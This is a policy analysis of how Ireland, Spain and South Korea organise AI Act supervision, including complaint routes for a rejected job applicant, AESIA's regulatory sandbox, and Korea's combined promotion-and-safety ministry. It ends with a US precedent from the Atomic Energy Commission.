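The National Disability Authority is not on the list. It is a state agency that does research, advises the government on disability policy and promotes products and buildings that everyone can use. Neither the act nor Lynch and Davis explain the omission. The most likely reason is that the EU's definition covers bodies that "supervise or enforce" EU laws on fundamental rights, while the authority mainly advises and doesn't decide discrimination cases.

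This explanation is incomplete. The authority monitors whether public bodies' websites meet EU accessibility rules, so it can reasonably claim to supervise at least one relevant law. The Environmental Protection Agency is on the list, although its work has much less to do with discrimination.

For disability rights, the main listed body is the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, Ireland's national human rights institution. It can help people bring discrimination cases, and it monitors whether the state carries out the UN disability convention. The National Disability Authority supports that monitoring with information and statistics. The commission is therefore better placed to confront a company or a ministry, while the authority probably knows more about how disabled people use a particular technology.

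They could work together on an AI case, but confidentiality rules might stop the commission from showing a company's documents to a body outside the list. The minister can solve this without a new act by adding the body to the list by regulation. A second regulation could let the authority sign cooperation agreements with the market surveillance authorities. Disabled people's own organisations would still have no formal place in the system.

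### A hiring tool that rejects people with speech impairments

Suppose an employer in Cork buys software that scores recorded job interviews. The software transcribes each answer and takes marks off for long pauses and words it can't recognise. It rejects a qualified applicant who stammers, and most other applicants with speech impairments.

She can complain in two ways, both to the Workplace Relations Commission, the state body that handles disputes at work. The first is an ordinary discrimination claim against the employer, which the commission can decide and award compensation for. The second is a complaint that someone has broken the AI Act. The commission's *WRC Role under EU AI Act* (2026) warns that this kind of complaint leads to checks on the market as a whole and brings no compensation.

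The act lets the applicant send the second complaint directly to the Workplace Relations Commission, but the commission asks people to use the AI Office's form. The Data Protection Commission's *How do I report an issue* directs people to the same office. Having a single place to send complaints is a clear improvement on Britain and Australia, where no body fills that role. But an applicant who fills in only that form may believe she has made a discrimination claim when she hasn't, and could miss the time limit for making one. The Office should tell people about both routes before they submit the form.

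Three bodies could look for evidence. The Workplace Relations Commission can demand the software developer's documents and training data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. Refusing is a criminal offence. The Human Rights and Equality Commission can obtain documents under Article 77 and ask for a test that compares applicants with and without speech impairments. The Data Protection Commission can examine how the employer and the developer used the recordings. The applicant can ask the employer for her own personal data, but she has no right to the developer's test results.

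If the evidence shows a breach of the AI Act, the Workplace Relations Commission can refer the case to an adjudicator. The developer might be fined for testing the product inadequately, and the employer for using it carelessly. Buying the software from someone else does not free the employer from responsibility. Any fine goes to the state, so the applicant would still need her discrimination claim.

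The AI Office would receive the form, choose where to send it, and tell her. It might find a speech-recognition expert for the investigators, help the employment and data protection bodies work together, and assign the adjudicator. It would not decide whether the software was unlawful or the employer had discriminated against her.

Timing is a larger difficulty, because the developer's main duties on testing, documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, don't apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, the developer may have no AI Act documents for the rights bodies to obtain under Article 77. Discrimination law already applies, but she would have to build a case mostly without those documents.

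The answer changes if the developer also claims that the software detects nervousness or enthusiasm in her voice. The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work, with narrow exceptions, and the Workplace Relations Commission says this protects job applicants too. The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. But a developer could avoid the ban by removing the emotion score, and the system would still reject people who stammer if it kept deducting marks for pauses.

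The commission's powers are also in some doubt. The commission says in its guidance that its supervision and enforcement powers under the AI Act still require further legislation. Yet the act already names it among the authorities that can seek fines, and the July order brought that entry into operation. An applicant reading the guidance could reasonably conclude that there was no point in complaining yet.

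### Speed and resources

The act went through parliament in about a month. The government published the bill on 19 June 2026. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026), the lower house first debated it on 24 June and finished on 30 June, and the upper house took it up the next day. Matheson observed with some surprise that parliament passed it without amendment.

A joint committee held four public hearings on an earlier draft between February and May but had not published a report on them by 23 June, the day before the first debate. Lynch and Davis did not have time to compare Ireland's arrangements with those of other countries in the detail they wanted. Members therefore voted on a distributed system without a full account of the alternatives.

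The government had a deadline, because more of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August. It also argued that the Irish act is a technical measure that adds nothing to companies' obligations under EU law. The act adds no obligations for companies, but it did involve political choices, because the EU left Ireland to decide whether to have a central office, how far a minister could direct it and who would settle overlaps. A few more weeks of debate might have exposed the gap over which authority takes the lead.

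The government can fix some of this through the further law it promised for autumn 2026, but money may be harder to find. In a July 2025 letter to ministers, *Ireland Should Urgently Designate Regulators To Enforce EU AI Act Prohibitions* (Shrishak, 2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the government to name the authorities and fund them adequately. The organisation was concerned about harm from TikTok's recommendation system but could not file a complaint under the AI Act until the state named an authority to receive one.

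The government has done the first. On the second, the AI Act requires each authority to have enough permanent staff with a deep understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Few of the fifteen are likely to have needed such people before. Lynch and Davis suggest that the AI Office's shared expertise may be meant to satisfy this requirement. That would be practical for a small country, but only if the Office can hire enough specialists. Its minister controls how many it hires.

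The enterprise minister, Peter Burke, called the Office a "strong, independent institution". Parliament should be able to check that claim against the Office's first strategy statement, which the Office must prepare as soon as practicable. The statement must cover three years and explain how the Office will use its resources, and the minister must lay it before both houses.

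## Spain's AI supervision agency and its regulatory sandbox

Spain's government approved the statute of its AI supervision agency, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA), in August 2023, almost ten months before the EU adopted the AI Act, which the agency was to enforce. Spain was the first European country with such an agency, according to slides from the prime minister's office, La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026). In November 2023 Spain adopted Europe's first rules for an AI sandbox, according to LUMSA's *Spain approves the first European rule on a controlled test environment*. The early start has helped the sandbox more than enforcement, because the bill that would have settled AESIA's power to fine companies lapsed in October 2026.

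### A secretary of state in the chair

BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023), which contains AESIA's statute, gives the agency its own legal personality and provides for its technical independence. It also attaches the agency to the digital ministry and makes that ministry's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI the agency's president. The board has nine members: the president, the director, four officials from the digital ministry, one each from the finance and industry ministries, and one outside expert on AI. The digital ministry therefore has five of the nine votes even without the director, whom the board appoints on the president's proposal. Human rights bodies, disability organisations and trade unions have no seats.

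The ministry also decided which of its officials would move to the new agency in A Coruña, and it pays the agency's costs until parliament approves a separate budget. AESIA may charge for some services, but only with the ministry's permission.

AESIA's statute lists twelve areas of work. Supervising AI systems and penalising breaches comes eleventh, after promoting test environments, running a voluntary certification scheme, training people, stimulating the market for innovative AI and encouraging partnerships with companies. The agency may also help to distribute public funds. The order of the list proves little, but the organisation chart has the same emphasis. One of the two subdirectorates deals with reports and testing facilities, the other deals with certification, trends, coordination and training, and neither has inspection in its title.

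The agency's purpose includes protecting people's privacy, equal treatment and other fundamental rights. The statute specifically mentions bias based on sex and ethnic origin, but it covers disability only through a general reference to every ground on which the law prohibits discrimination.

### What other authorities keep

The statute leaves medicines and medical devices to the health ministry and the medicines agency, and working conditions to the labour ministry and its inspectorate. In May 2026 the government sent parliament a bill that would have divided supervision under the AI Act in more detail (Congreso de los Diputados, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, 2026).

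| Authority | What it would have supervised |
|---|---|
| AESIA | High-risk systems that no other authority covers, and systems used in elections |
| Data protection agency (AEPD) | Border control, and biometric identification and categorisation |
| General Council of the Judiciary | AI in the courts |
| Existing product and financial regulators | AI in the products and services they already oversee |

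Spain's design is therefore less centralised than the phrase "a single AI agency" suggests, but it deals with weak regulators better than Ireland's does. If a product regulator reported that it lacked the means to supervise AI, AESIA could have taken over the work temporarily. It could also have lent technical staff by agreement.

AESIA would have run a single window for complaints from anyone who suspected a breach of the AI Act. A complaint from a rejected job applicant, for example, could have started an investigation, but it would not have made the applicant a party to any penalty proceedings.

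Under the bill, government departments would have faced warnings and orders to fix violations instead of fines. Central government bodies would also have had to register their AI systems and appoint an officer to coordinate their use. However, the bill would have strengthened the secrecy of automated systems that detect tax fraud, which are among the most likely to accuse people wrongly.

The plan was weakest on elections, where it made AESIA, whose president is a political appointee, the supervisor of AI systems. The government explained that EU law requires especially independent supervisors for AI in border control, justice and democratic processes, and it chose the data protection agency and the judicial council for the first two partly for that reason. The bill allowed six months to change AESIA's legal form, which might have reduced the ministry's control over the agency.

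### A regulator with a disputed power to fine

On 5 October 2026 Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called an election for 29 November. The AI bill lapsed because parliament was dissolved, as *La IA ya no está en el horizonte* (González Senosiain, 2026) points out. More than 300 other proposals also lapsed, and parliament will debate them again only if someone reintroduces them, according to *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (Civio, 2026).

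The lapse leaves AESIA's main power in doubt. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reports that the agency has had full power since August 2025 to impose fines of up to €35 million. The figure and the date come from the AI Act, but it leaves each country to write its own penalty rules. In the bill's explanatory memorandum, the government argued that only an act of parliament can define the offences, grade the penalties and give an authority the power to impose them.

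AESIA's statute is a royal decree, which ranks below an act of parliament. If the government's reading is right, a company that AESIA fined today would have a strong ground for appeal. The EU's bans and duties still bind companies in Spain, and AESIA can still advise them, but because courts might overturn its fines, it has little leverage over a company that ignores its advice.

The data protection agency doesn't have this problem, because data protection law already gives it powers. In September it formally warned a company that was considering an AI tool to screen and assess CVs (AEPD, *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA*, 2026). Two weeks later it warned two local councils about their plans for video surveillance with AI functions (AEPD, 2026). But its remit covers the use of personal data, and a tool can handle that data lawfully while still ranking CVs badly.

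Workers gained another protection on the day Sánchez called the election. González Senosiain reports that employers must now explain in writing the algorithms used in decisions about each person's employment. That goes further than Australia's new privacy rule, which requires only a general statement in a privacy policy.

### How a sandbox works

AESIA's other main job is to help companies comply, and the sandbox is its most developed tool for this. A start-up with software that ranks job applications would go through five steps:

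1. The authority publishes a call that says which systems and companies it will admit. Spain's ministry issued its call in December 2024 and explained it to companies the next month in Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas* (2025).
2. Officials score the applications against published criteria. Spain's included how innovative a system was and how close it was to being ready for use.
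3. The start-up and the authority agree on a plan. It sets out what they will test, for how long, on whose data and with what safeguards. They might first run the software on old applications and compare how it ranks equally qualified men and women.
4. The start-up carries out the tests and corrects the faults it finds. The authority explains what the law requires and can stop a test that puts people at serious risk.
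5. The authority writes an exit report on what the start-up did and what came of it. The start-up can show the report to the bodies that later check its product, and they must take it into account.

The sandbox gives participants limited legal relief. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, authorities can't fine a participant for breaking the Act during the tests if it keeps to the sandbox plan and follows their guidance in good faith. This protection extends to another law, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law took an active part in the sandbox and gave guidance on that law.

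The participant remains liable for any harm to other people. If the start-up tested its software on real vacancies and unlawfully rejected a qualified woman, she could still claim compensation. An exit report does not certify the product, so the start-up would still have to complete the normal checks before selling it.

Even this limited relief meant little in Spain's first round. The government designed the sandbox to test compliance with the AI Act while the Act was still a proposal, as the title of BOE's *Real Decreto 817/2023, de 8 de noviembre* (2023) shows. The duties for high-risk systems were not yet in force, so companies faced no fines for breaching them and joined to practise complying.

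### Twelve systems and sixteen guides

In 2025 the ministry admitted twelve high-risk systems to the sandbox, in fields including biometrics, employment, essential services, critical infrastructure and medical devices. The companies tried to apply the Act's requirements to their own products, and officials learned which requirements needed more explanation.

In December 2025 AESIA published 16 guides based on this work. Two introduce the Act, and thirteen each explain a duty or procedure, such as managing risks, choosing training data, keeping logs, arranging human oversight or reporting incidents. The last explains how companies can use the accompanying checklists. The guides turn general phrases in the Act into tasks an engineer can carry out, but they are not binding.

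They also make the scheme fairer. Without them, twelve companies would have learned what the regulator expected while their competitors had to guess. A small firm that never applied can now use the same checklists.

The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026) called the experience with the sandbox satisfactory when it sent the bill to parliament, but it was judging its own scheme. The sandbox did produce guides, but these show only that officials and companies learned how to document compliance, not that the twelve systems became safer. The companies also chose to take part, and a developer with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer.

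### The evidence from finance

The best evidence that sandboxes help companies comes from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which opened the first one in 2016. Firms in the sandbox test new financial products on a limited number of real customers, and the FCA can give them individual guidance or waive some of its own rules.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), a Bank for International Settlements paper, found that firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering a sandbox, relative to firms that did not enter. Their probability of raising any capital rose by about half.

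The FCA selects promising firms that might have attracted investors anyway, so a simple comparison of participants with other firms would be misleading. To account for this, the economists compared firms admitted in earlier groups with firms admitted in later ones, which had passed the same selection. They also matched participants with similar firms that never took part. Both methods supported the main result.

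The paper suggests two explanations. Investors know little about a young firm, and its admission to the sandbox shows that a regulator has looked at it. Participation also reduces the firm's legal costs and its uncertainty about the rules. The comparison between groups makes the result fairly convincing, although the firms did not enter at random.

The study can't show whether customers were better off. Investors put money into firms they expect to grow, and a firm with a harmful product can grow quickly. If admission to a sandbox reassures investors, some of the extra capital may reflect the regulator's reputation more than any improvement in the product. Buyers of AI products could likewise give too much weight to a firm's place in a sandbox.

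The FCA's own *Regulatory Sandbox Lessons Learned Report* (2017) has a similar limit. It says that about 90 percent of the firms in the first group that completed tests continued towards a wider launch. A high rate could mean that the tests removed faults or that they were too easy.

AI sandboxes are harder to study in this way. The firms in the FCA's sandbox all work in finance and joined in successive groups, which can be compared. Spain's twelve systems, which range from employment to medical devices, are too few and too varied to give a reliable average. A study of safety would need to follow both participants and rejected applicants after launch, and count incidents, upheld complaints and regulator-ordered corrections. The sandboxes that other EU countries must open could start collecting these figures with their first call for applications. If they wait, evaluators will again have to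 rely on investment, which is already recorded.

### One agency or several regulators

In March 2023 Patrick Vallance, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, recommended an AI sandbox that several regulators would run together. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a voluntary group of four regulators, could convene it and bring in others. At the end of each test, the regulators would jointly decide on rules or licences.

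Sanchez-Graells (2023), a legal scholar at the University of Bristol, opposed this in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*. He preferred a sandbox led by a single AI authority, which would call in the relevant sectoral regulator for each project. The competition and data protection authorities might be needed in most projects, but the financial regulator would have nothing to contribute to a test of, say, traffic software.

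He also doubted that a joint decision would work. Regulators have different legal duties, and the proposal had no rule for cases where one thought a product safe and another thought it unlawful. Under a majority vote, three regulators could overrule the one whose law the product broke. It was also unclear whether a company using personal data would still have to go through the data protection regulator's existing sandbox.

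Accountability would also suffer if the forum took decisions on behalf of its members. In practice it would become an AI regulator without a statute, and people harmed by its decisions would struggle to work out whom to challenge.

The case for joint control is that regulators know their own fields and already have legal powers in them. A single AI agency can't promise a hospital that the medicines regulator will accept a diagnostic tool. If the agency gives advice on medical law, the company testing the tool may leave the sandbox with advice that the medicines regulator rejects.

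This is a good argument for giving sectoral regulators a decision to make, but not for having them all run the scheme. Sanchez-Graells's model keeps their expertise, because the central authority brings them in. Article 57 also gives participants in an EU sandbox a strong reason to want sectoral regulators involved, since participants get no protection under those regulators' laws unless the regulators take part.

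In October 2025, Britain's technology department proposed an AI Growth Lab, a sandbox for the whole economy in which the government could temporarily relax particular rules while companies tested products under supervision. The department asked whether the government should run the lab centrally or a lead regulator should run each test. Ministers have since planned a bill to create powers for such sandboxes.

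A lead regulator would avoid the confusion of the 2023 proposal because one body would be responsible for each test, though that body might still lack enough AI engineers. A centrally run lab could share engineers between tests, but ministers who want growth would then decide which rules to relax. The choice matters more in the Growth Lab than in Spain's sandbox because a British company might be excused from a rule that protects its customers, whereas Spanish participants had to practise obeying the rules.

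Spain's lapsed bill came close to what Sanchez-Graells wanted. AESIA would have run the main sandbox, and other supervisory authorities could have opened their own within their fields. The government chose supervisors to run the sandboxes so that the advice given to companies would match how the law was later enforced. Policy makers and bodies that defend fundamental rights in the field concerned would have helped govern each sandbox.

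That is the best of the available arrangements, with one addition. The agency should handle applications, provide the engineers and write the exit report, and each sectoral regulator should decide in writing whether the test complies with the law it enforces. If a regulator objects, the test should not go ahead until the company has changed the plan. AESIA's engineers could measure the hiring software's bias, for example, while the data protection agency and the labour inspectorate decided whether the test was lawful.

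### When the supervisor is also the adviser

Officials who work with a developer for months can come to see the product as the developer does, because they know the engineers, have watched them fix faults and want the project to succeed. If the product later harms someone, the agency may have to investigate a system its own staff helped shape, and a penalty would suggest that their advice was poor.

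Sanchez-Graells thought the 2023 British plan did not address the risk of regulatory capture. The plan also proposed involving standards bodies, in which companies often have a large say, without addressing how that might affect public decisions. He warned that industry participants could easily outmatch underfunded regulators in skill.

A single agency with good engineers is less exposed to that problem but more exposed to industry influence, because companies have only one body to win over if AESIA both advises and enforces. AESIA also has a duty to stimulate the AI market, and its president's main job in government is digital policy. The bill would have helped by involving rights bodies, provided they had staff who could follow a technical test.

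Separating the sandbox from enforcement completely would remove the conflict but also much of the benefit, because a company gains little from advice that inspectors can ignore. It would be better to divide the work within the agency, with one team advising participants and inspectors who had not worked with a company handling any later case against it. The inspectors would honour written advice the company had followed, but would otherwise treat the company like any other.

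The agency could make favouritism easier to detect by publishing a summary of every exit report, without trade secrets, that includes the faults it found and the tests it stopped. If it never stops a test or sends a product back for major changes, the sandbox's overseers should ask why, although the agency may have admitted only excellent companies.

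## South Korea: one law and one ministry for promotion and safety

South Korea gives one ministry a wider remit than any body described so far. Under a law in force since 22 January 2026, the Ministry of Science and ICT trains AI specialists, supplies data and helps companies grow. It also writes the safety rules for those companies, investigates them and can fine them. For at least the first year, though, it has suspended fines and nearly all investigations.

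### Why the government wanted a single law

The law's full title includes both the development of AI and the creation of "a foundation for trust". In the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the first article also combines these aims, stating that the act should protect human rights and dignity while strengthening national competitiveness. Digital Today reports that the ministry describes its approach as "minimum necessary regulation", with broad support for the industry and few obligations.

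Park (2026) explains in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* that the ministry also had a political reason to put promotion and regulation in one bill, which was to give each side something to vote for. Companies wanted support, while campaigners and progressive lawmakers wanted safeguards. Officials implied to him that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promotion and needed the regulatory parts to get the bill through.

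An earlier version of the bill had lapsed in 2024. Civil society groups and the National Human Rights Commission opposed its principle that the state should allow new AI products first and regulate them later. The next parliament dropped the principle, merged 19 bills into one and passed it on 26 December 2024. The chair of the judiciary committee had urged members to pass the bill first and fix it later.

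Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, also believes that the ministry chose a law for the whole economy to extend its authority before rival ministries could extend theirs. He is not neutral, since he advised the ministry against such a law in 2021 and now belongs to a presidential council that wants it amended. The bill's history supports his account of the political bargain better than this claim about the ministry's ambitions.

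### Who does what

The act names four main bodies:

- **The Presidential Council on National AI Strategy** sets the direction of policy and coordinates ministries. In February 2026 it completed an action plan with 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, according to Lee (2026), in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*.
- **The Ministry of Science and ICT** runs most of the promotion and enforces the rules. It can order a company to correct a breach or suspend a service.
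- **The AI Policy Center** is meant to help develop policy, but Lee found in July 2026 that the ministry had still not set it up.
- **The AI Safety Institute** studies and tests AI systems. It opened on 27 November 2024, as The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) reports, and the act later gave it a basis in law.

The AI safety institute is part of a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. It has three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. The ministry had it draft the safety guideline for the largest models. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, proposes a larger role, in which the law would authorise the safety institute to test systems already in use in sensitive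 sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings. Parliament and the public could then compare the ministry's account of an industry it promotes with independent test results.

The presidential council has already acted as a check on the ministry. In its action plan, the council criticised the act's regulatory provisions for lacking clarity, fairness, enforceability and consistency with other countries' rules, and told the ministry to prepare changes. A council close to the president can do this more easily than a coordinator like Ireland's AI Office, which has no authority over ministers.

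Parliamentary oversight is weaker. The committee that supervises the ministry also deals with broadcasting, one of the most contested subjects in Korean politics. Park counts 11 former journalists among its 20 members, and only three people with a scientific or technical background.

### Promotion and safety side by side

The table lists the main promotional tasks alongside companies' duties. It follows the Ministry of Science and ICT's official list of articles (2026) and Park's translation of the main regulatory provisions.

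| Promotion by the government | Duties of companies |
|---|---|
| Train and attract AI specialists (Article 21) | Tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact or generative AI (31) |
| Make training data available (15) | Label AI-generated output, including deepfakes (31) |
| Build facilities for trying out AI (24) | Manage the risks of the largest models and report to the ministry (32) |
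| Help small firms and start-ups (17, 18) | Check whether a product counts as high-impact (33) |
| Help people pay for AI products (17-2) | For high-impact AI, plan for risks, explain results, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records (34) |
| Support AI clusters and data centres (23, 25) | Try to assess high-impact AI's effects on fundamental rights (35) |
| Help companies expand abroad (22) | Appoint a representative in Korea, if a large foreign company (36) |

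Lawmakers say that 80 to 90 percent of the act concerns promotion. That is accurate only if everything except companies' duties, which take up six of the 46 articles, counts as promotion. The chapter on promotion has 17 articles, and many of the remaining articles deal with definitions, committees and procedure.

Spending is another indication of the balance between promotion and safety. Early in 2026 the government announced a fund of 763.2 billion won (about US$500 million) for companies in AI, semiconductors, displays and other technologies. In March the ministry announced 8.6 trillion won (about US$5.7 billion) for research on technologies it considers strategic. Both programmes are separate from the act and cover much more than AI, so they overstate spending on AI promotion. But the fund alone is about 25,000 times the act's maximum fine of 30 million won. A company that depends on government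 support may worry more about losing it than about being fined.

The ministry develops skills itself, whereas Australia leaves this to colleges and other agencies. The ministry's AI Graduate School Program, for example, supports Seoul National University. The act also includes incentives to attract foreign experts. The graduate program provided 5 percent of the funding for Park's article, which describes the ministry's support for criticism of its own policy as a sign of Korea's commitment to free speech.

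The government opened public research facilities to companies as test beds for their products, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Implementation of the AI Basic Act*.

The act's promotion and safety provisions fit together best in public procurement. Agencies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority to products whose suppliers have assessed the effects on fundamental rights. A separate rule gives AI products priority in public procurement more generally, and the government approved the details in July, as MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reports. A ministry responsible for both promotion and safety can therefore reward companies for taking care as well as punish them for failing to. It could also require a rights assessment before giving a company a grant.

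### The largest models and foreign companies

The duty to manage the risks of the largest models depends mainly on the computing power used to train them. The act's enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The duty applies only if the model also uses the most advanced technology and could seriously and broadly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Its developer must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, monitor safety accidents and send the results to the ministry.

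ITIF objects that computing power does not reliably predict risk. Park adds that models now gain much of their ability from the computing they do while answering, which the threshold ignores. When he wrote in early 2026, no Korean model had reached the threshold, and probably only a few American models had. The strictest safety rule did not yet apply to any of the Korean developers that the ministry was trying to help, so it was still unknown whether the ministry would enforce it firmly against them.

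Foreign companies need a representative in Korea if they pass any one of several thresholds, such as a million daily users or total annual revenue of one trillion won.

The user figure is the average number of users in Korea from October to December. The representative deals with the government on the company's behalf, so officials know whom to call. In Australia, by contrast, OpenAI reported its agent's breach to a public mailbox.

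### Whom the act protects

The act's list of high-impact uses includes hiring and loan decisions, medical devices, drinking water, energy, transport, school assessment and public services. The ministry narrowed this list in its guidelines. For hiring, the guideline covers only fully automated systems, so a program that ranks applicants for a human recruiter would generally not be covered. The ministry said that few current uses qualified apart from highly automated cars, and that the rules were aimed at future risks.

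The Korean act gives a job applicant little protection even when the hiring tool is fully automated. In Park's example, a developer makes the tool, a start-up resells it, an employer uses it, and a person applies for a job. The EU's AI Act gives the developer and the employer duties that protect the applicant. The Korean act protects "users", which the ministry interprets to include the employer. The developer and the reseller must therefore protect the employer, but the employer has no duties under the high-impact rules and the applicant is not a protected user.

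Park traces this partly to the ministry's history. The ministry grew out of a merger between a science ministry and a telecommunications ministry, and the telecommunications side took charge of AI. Telecoms law protects customers from powerful network operators. When an employer buys hiring software, the employer is the customer and can usually protect itself through a contract, but a job applicant has no contract with the developer.

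The ministry also wanted to spare businesses across the economy from new duties without asking parliament to amend the act. That aim is reasonable, but pursuing it moved some duties to companies that can't easily carry them out. A reseller, for example, is supposed to assess a tool's effects on applicants it never meets. The guidelines do recommend some protection for people the system affects. They also don't bind the courts, so a judge could decide that the act covers employers, which Park considers the more natural reading.

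### A year without fines

Companies have had to obey the act since January 2026, but the ministry suspended investigations and fines for at least a year. It can still investigate serious matters, such as deaths or human rights abuses. Enforcement in 2026 has therefore consisted mostly of guidance.

Companies had asked for more leniency. One lawmaker's proposal for a three-year delay failed in committee, and in December 2025 the ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). In a survey published that month, 98 percent of 101 AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. The survey shows why the ministry chose a gentle start, but it came before the final guidelines, so it doesn't measure how ready those firms are now.

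Amazon Web Services, which sells computing services to AI companies, has held up the Korean approach as an example for other countries (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*). Companies subject to the law have a reason to favor its year without penalties.

The suspension ends in January 2027 unless the government extends it. The Korean newspaper Electronic Times reported that the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked for an extension on 8 December. The federation argued that the ministry had still not settled the detailed criteria for high-impact AI and labelling. The complaint is fair, because a company can't reliably follow a rule that may change. But repeated extensions would reward the ministry for leaving its rules unfinished.

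Lee would instead phase in enforcement and raise the penalties. The maximum fine, about US$20,000, would mean little to a large company, and the EU's maximum is roughly 2,000 times higher. An order to suspend a service would be a much stronger deterrent, if the ministry were willing to use it against a company it had helped to build.

### The Human Rights Commission and civil society

The National Human Rights Commission of Korea intervened at least three times. In 2023 it asked parliament to remove the "allow first, regulate later" principle and to introduce human rights impact assessments. Parliament removed the principle but only partly adopted the assessments. Companies must "endeavor" to assess high-impact products, but the ministry can't fine them or issue an order if they don't.

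In September 2025 the commission opposed any postponement of the regulatory provisions. The act took effect on time, though the suspension of fines gave companies much of the relief that a postponement would have. In December 2025 the commission said the draft decree should do more to protect human dignity and warned that unclear wording would leave gaps. Three days after the commission published this opinion, the ministry announced that it would keep the decree largely as drafted.

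Four civil society groups followed the law closely: the lawyers' association Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, the Digital Justice Network and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. They wanted the law to ban some uses of AI, as the EU's does, but it bans none. When the law took effect, they said it turned "a blind eye" to people's safety and human rights.

Sexual deepfakes illustrate their concern. In January 2026 people could use xAI's Grok model to turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. Lee points out that the AI act would require only a label on such an image, with a fine of up to 30 million won for leaving it out. A separate law on sexual violence allows up to five years in prison for making such an image with intent to distribute it. Criminal law therefore protects the victim, while the AI act mainly helps viewers recognise the image as fake.

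In August 2026 the government added national ethics principles, built on three core values and seven guidelines. Experts cited in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) said the principles were closer to a declaration of values than to enforceable rules. The government plans to follow them with self-assessment checklists for each sector.

### Disabled people as customers and applicants

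An amendment in January 2026 made it easier for disabled people and other "AI-vulnerable" groups to access AI, partly by helping with the cost. In May the ministry proposed adding farm workers and women returning to work after a career break to these groups, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*.

This is a useful result of combining promotion with social aims. A ministry that already subsidises AI can help a blind person buy a program that describes images, which a testing institute could not do. But the subsidy only helps disabled people with AI they buy themselves, and many of the harms they face come from systems bought by others. Under the amended act, an impact assessment must take account of vulnerable groups. A developer that carried one out properly might discover that its hiring tool marks down people who stammer. But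 the assessment is effectively voluntary, so developers that expect it to reveal problems can skip it.

### Other regulators in the same field

The decree handles some overlaps well. It exempts digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of the high-impact duties if they comply with their own sector's laws, so their manufacturers don't have to prove the same thing to two authorities.

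Responsibility for consumer protection is less clear. In January 2026 the media and communications regulator issued a guideline stating that telecommunications law also applies broadly to AI services. The courts may not accept this. In 2023 the Supreme Court cancelled a penalty that the regulator's predecessor had imposed on Facebook for rerouting network traffic, because telecommunications law did not prohibit what the company had done. Until a court or parliament settles the question, an AI company may have to satisfy two authorities that claim responsibility for protecting its users.

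Personal data has its own law and its own regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025) explains that this law gives people rights to consent and to information where AI uses their data. These rights belong to the person whose data is processed, regardless of who bought the software. A rejected job applicant therefore has a clearer claim under the privacy law than under the AI act, although she would need more than access to her own data to prove that the tool was biased.

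## Agencies told both to promote an industry and to keep it safe: nuclear power and offshore oil

The United States has twice made a single agency responsible for both developing an energy industry and keeping it safe, as South Korea has now done with AI. Congress split the nuclear agency in 1974, and the Interior Department broke up the offshore oil and gas agency after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. People who want safety agencies to have a narrow remit usually cite these two cases. The nuclear case supports their view fairly well, but the oil case is less clear, and in July 2026 the department put two of the oil agency's three parts back together.

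### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946. A 1954 law made commercial nuclear power possible and required the AEC both to encourage the industry and to regulate its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which replaced the AEC, writes in its *History* that the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry's growth.

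During the 1960s, a growing number of critics called the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) rules too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant location and the environment, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. One of the fiercest disputes was over the emergency systems that flood a reactor's core to keep it from melting if it loses its cooling water. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water escaped through the simulated leak instead of reaching the core. The AEC replied that the test equipment was too small to represent a real reactor, and it kept licensing plants under interim rules. At public hearings that began in 1972, experts from the government's own laboratories questioned those rules. Critics also objected that the division in charge of safety research was developing new reactors and had a reason to spend its money on that work instead.

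This showed that the AEC was approving plants while its own experts disagreed about one of the plants' main safety systems, but it did not prove that a real cooling system would fail.

By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. Supporters presumably hoped that the public would trust a separate regulator more. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act that October, and the NRC opened on 19 January 1975 alongside a new agency for energy research and development, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), official historians of the NRC and the energy department. Besides safety, the act was meant to make management more efficient, according to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974).

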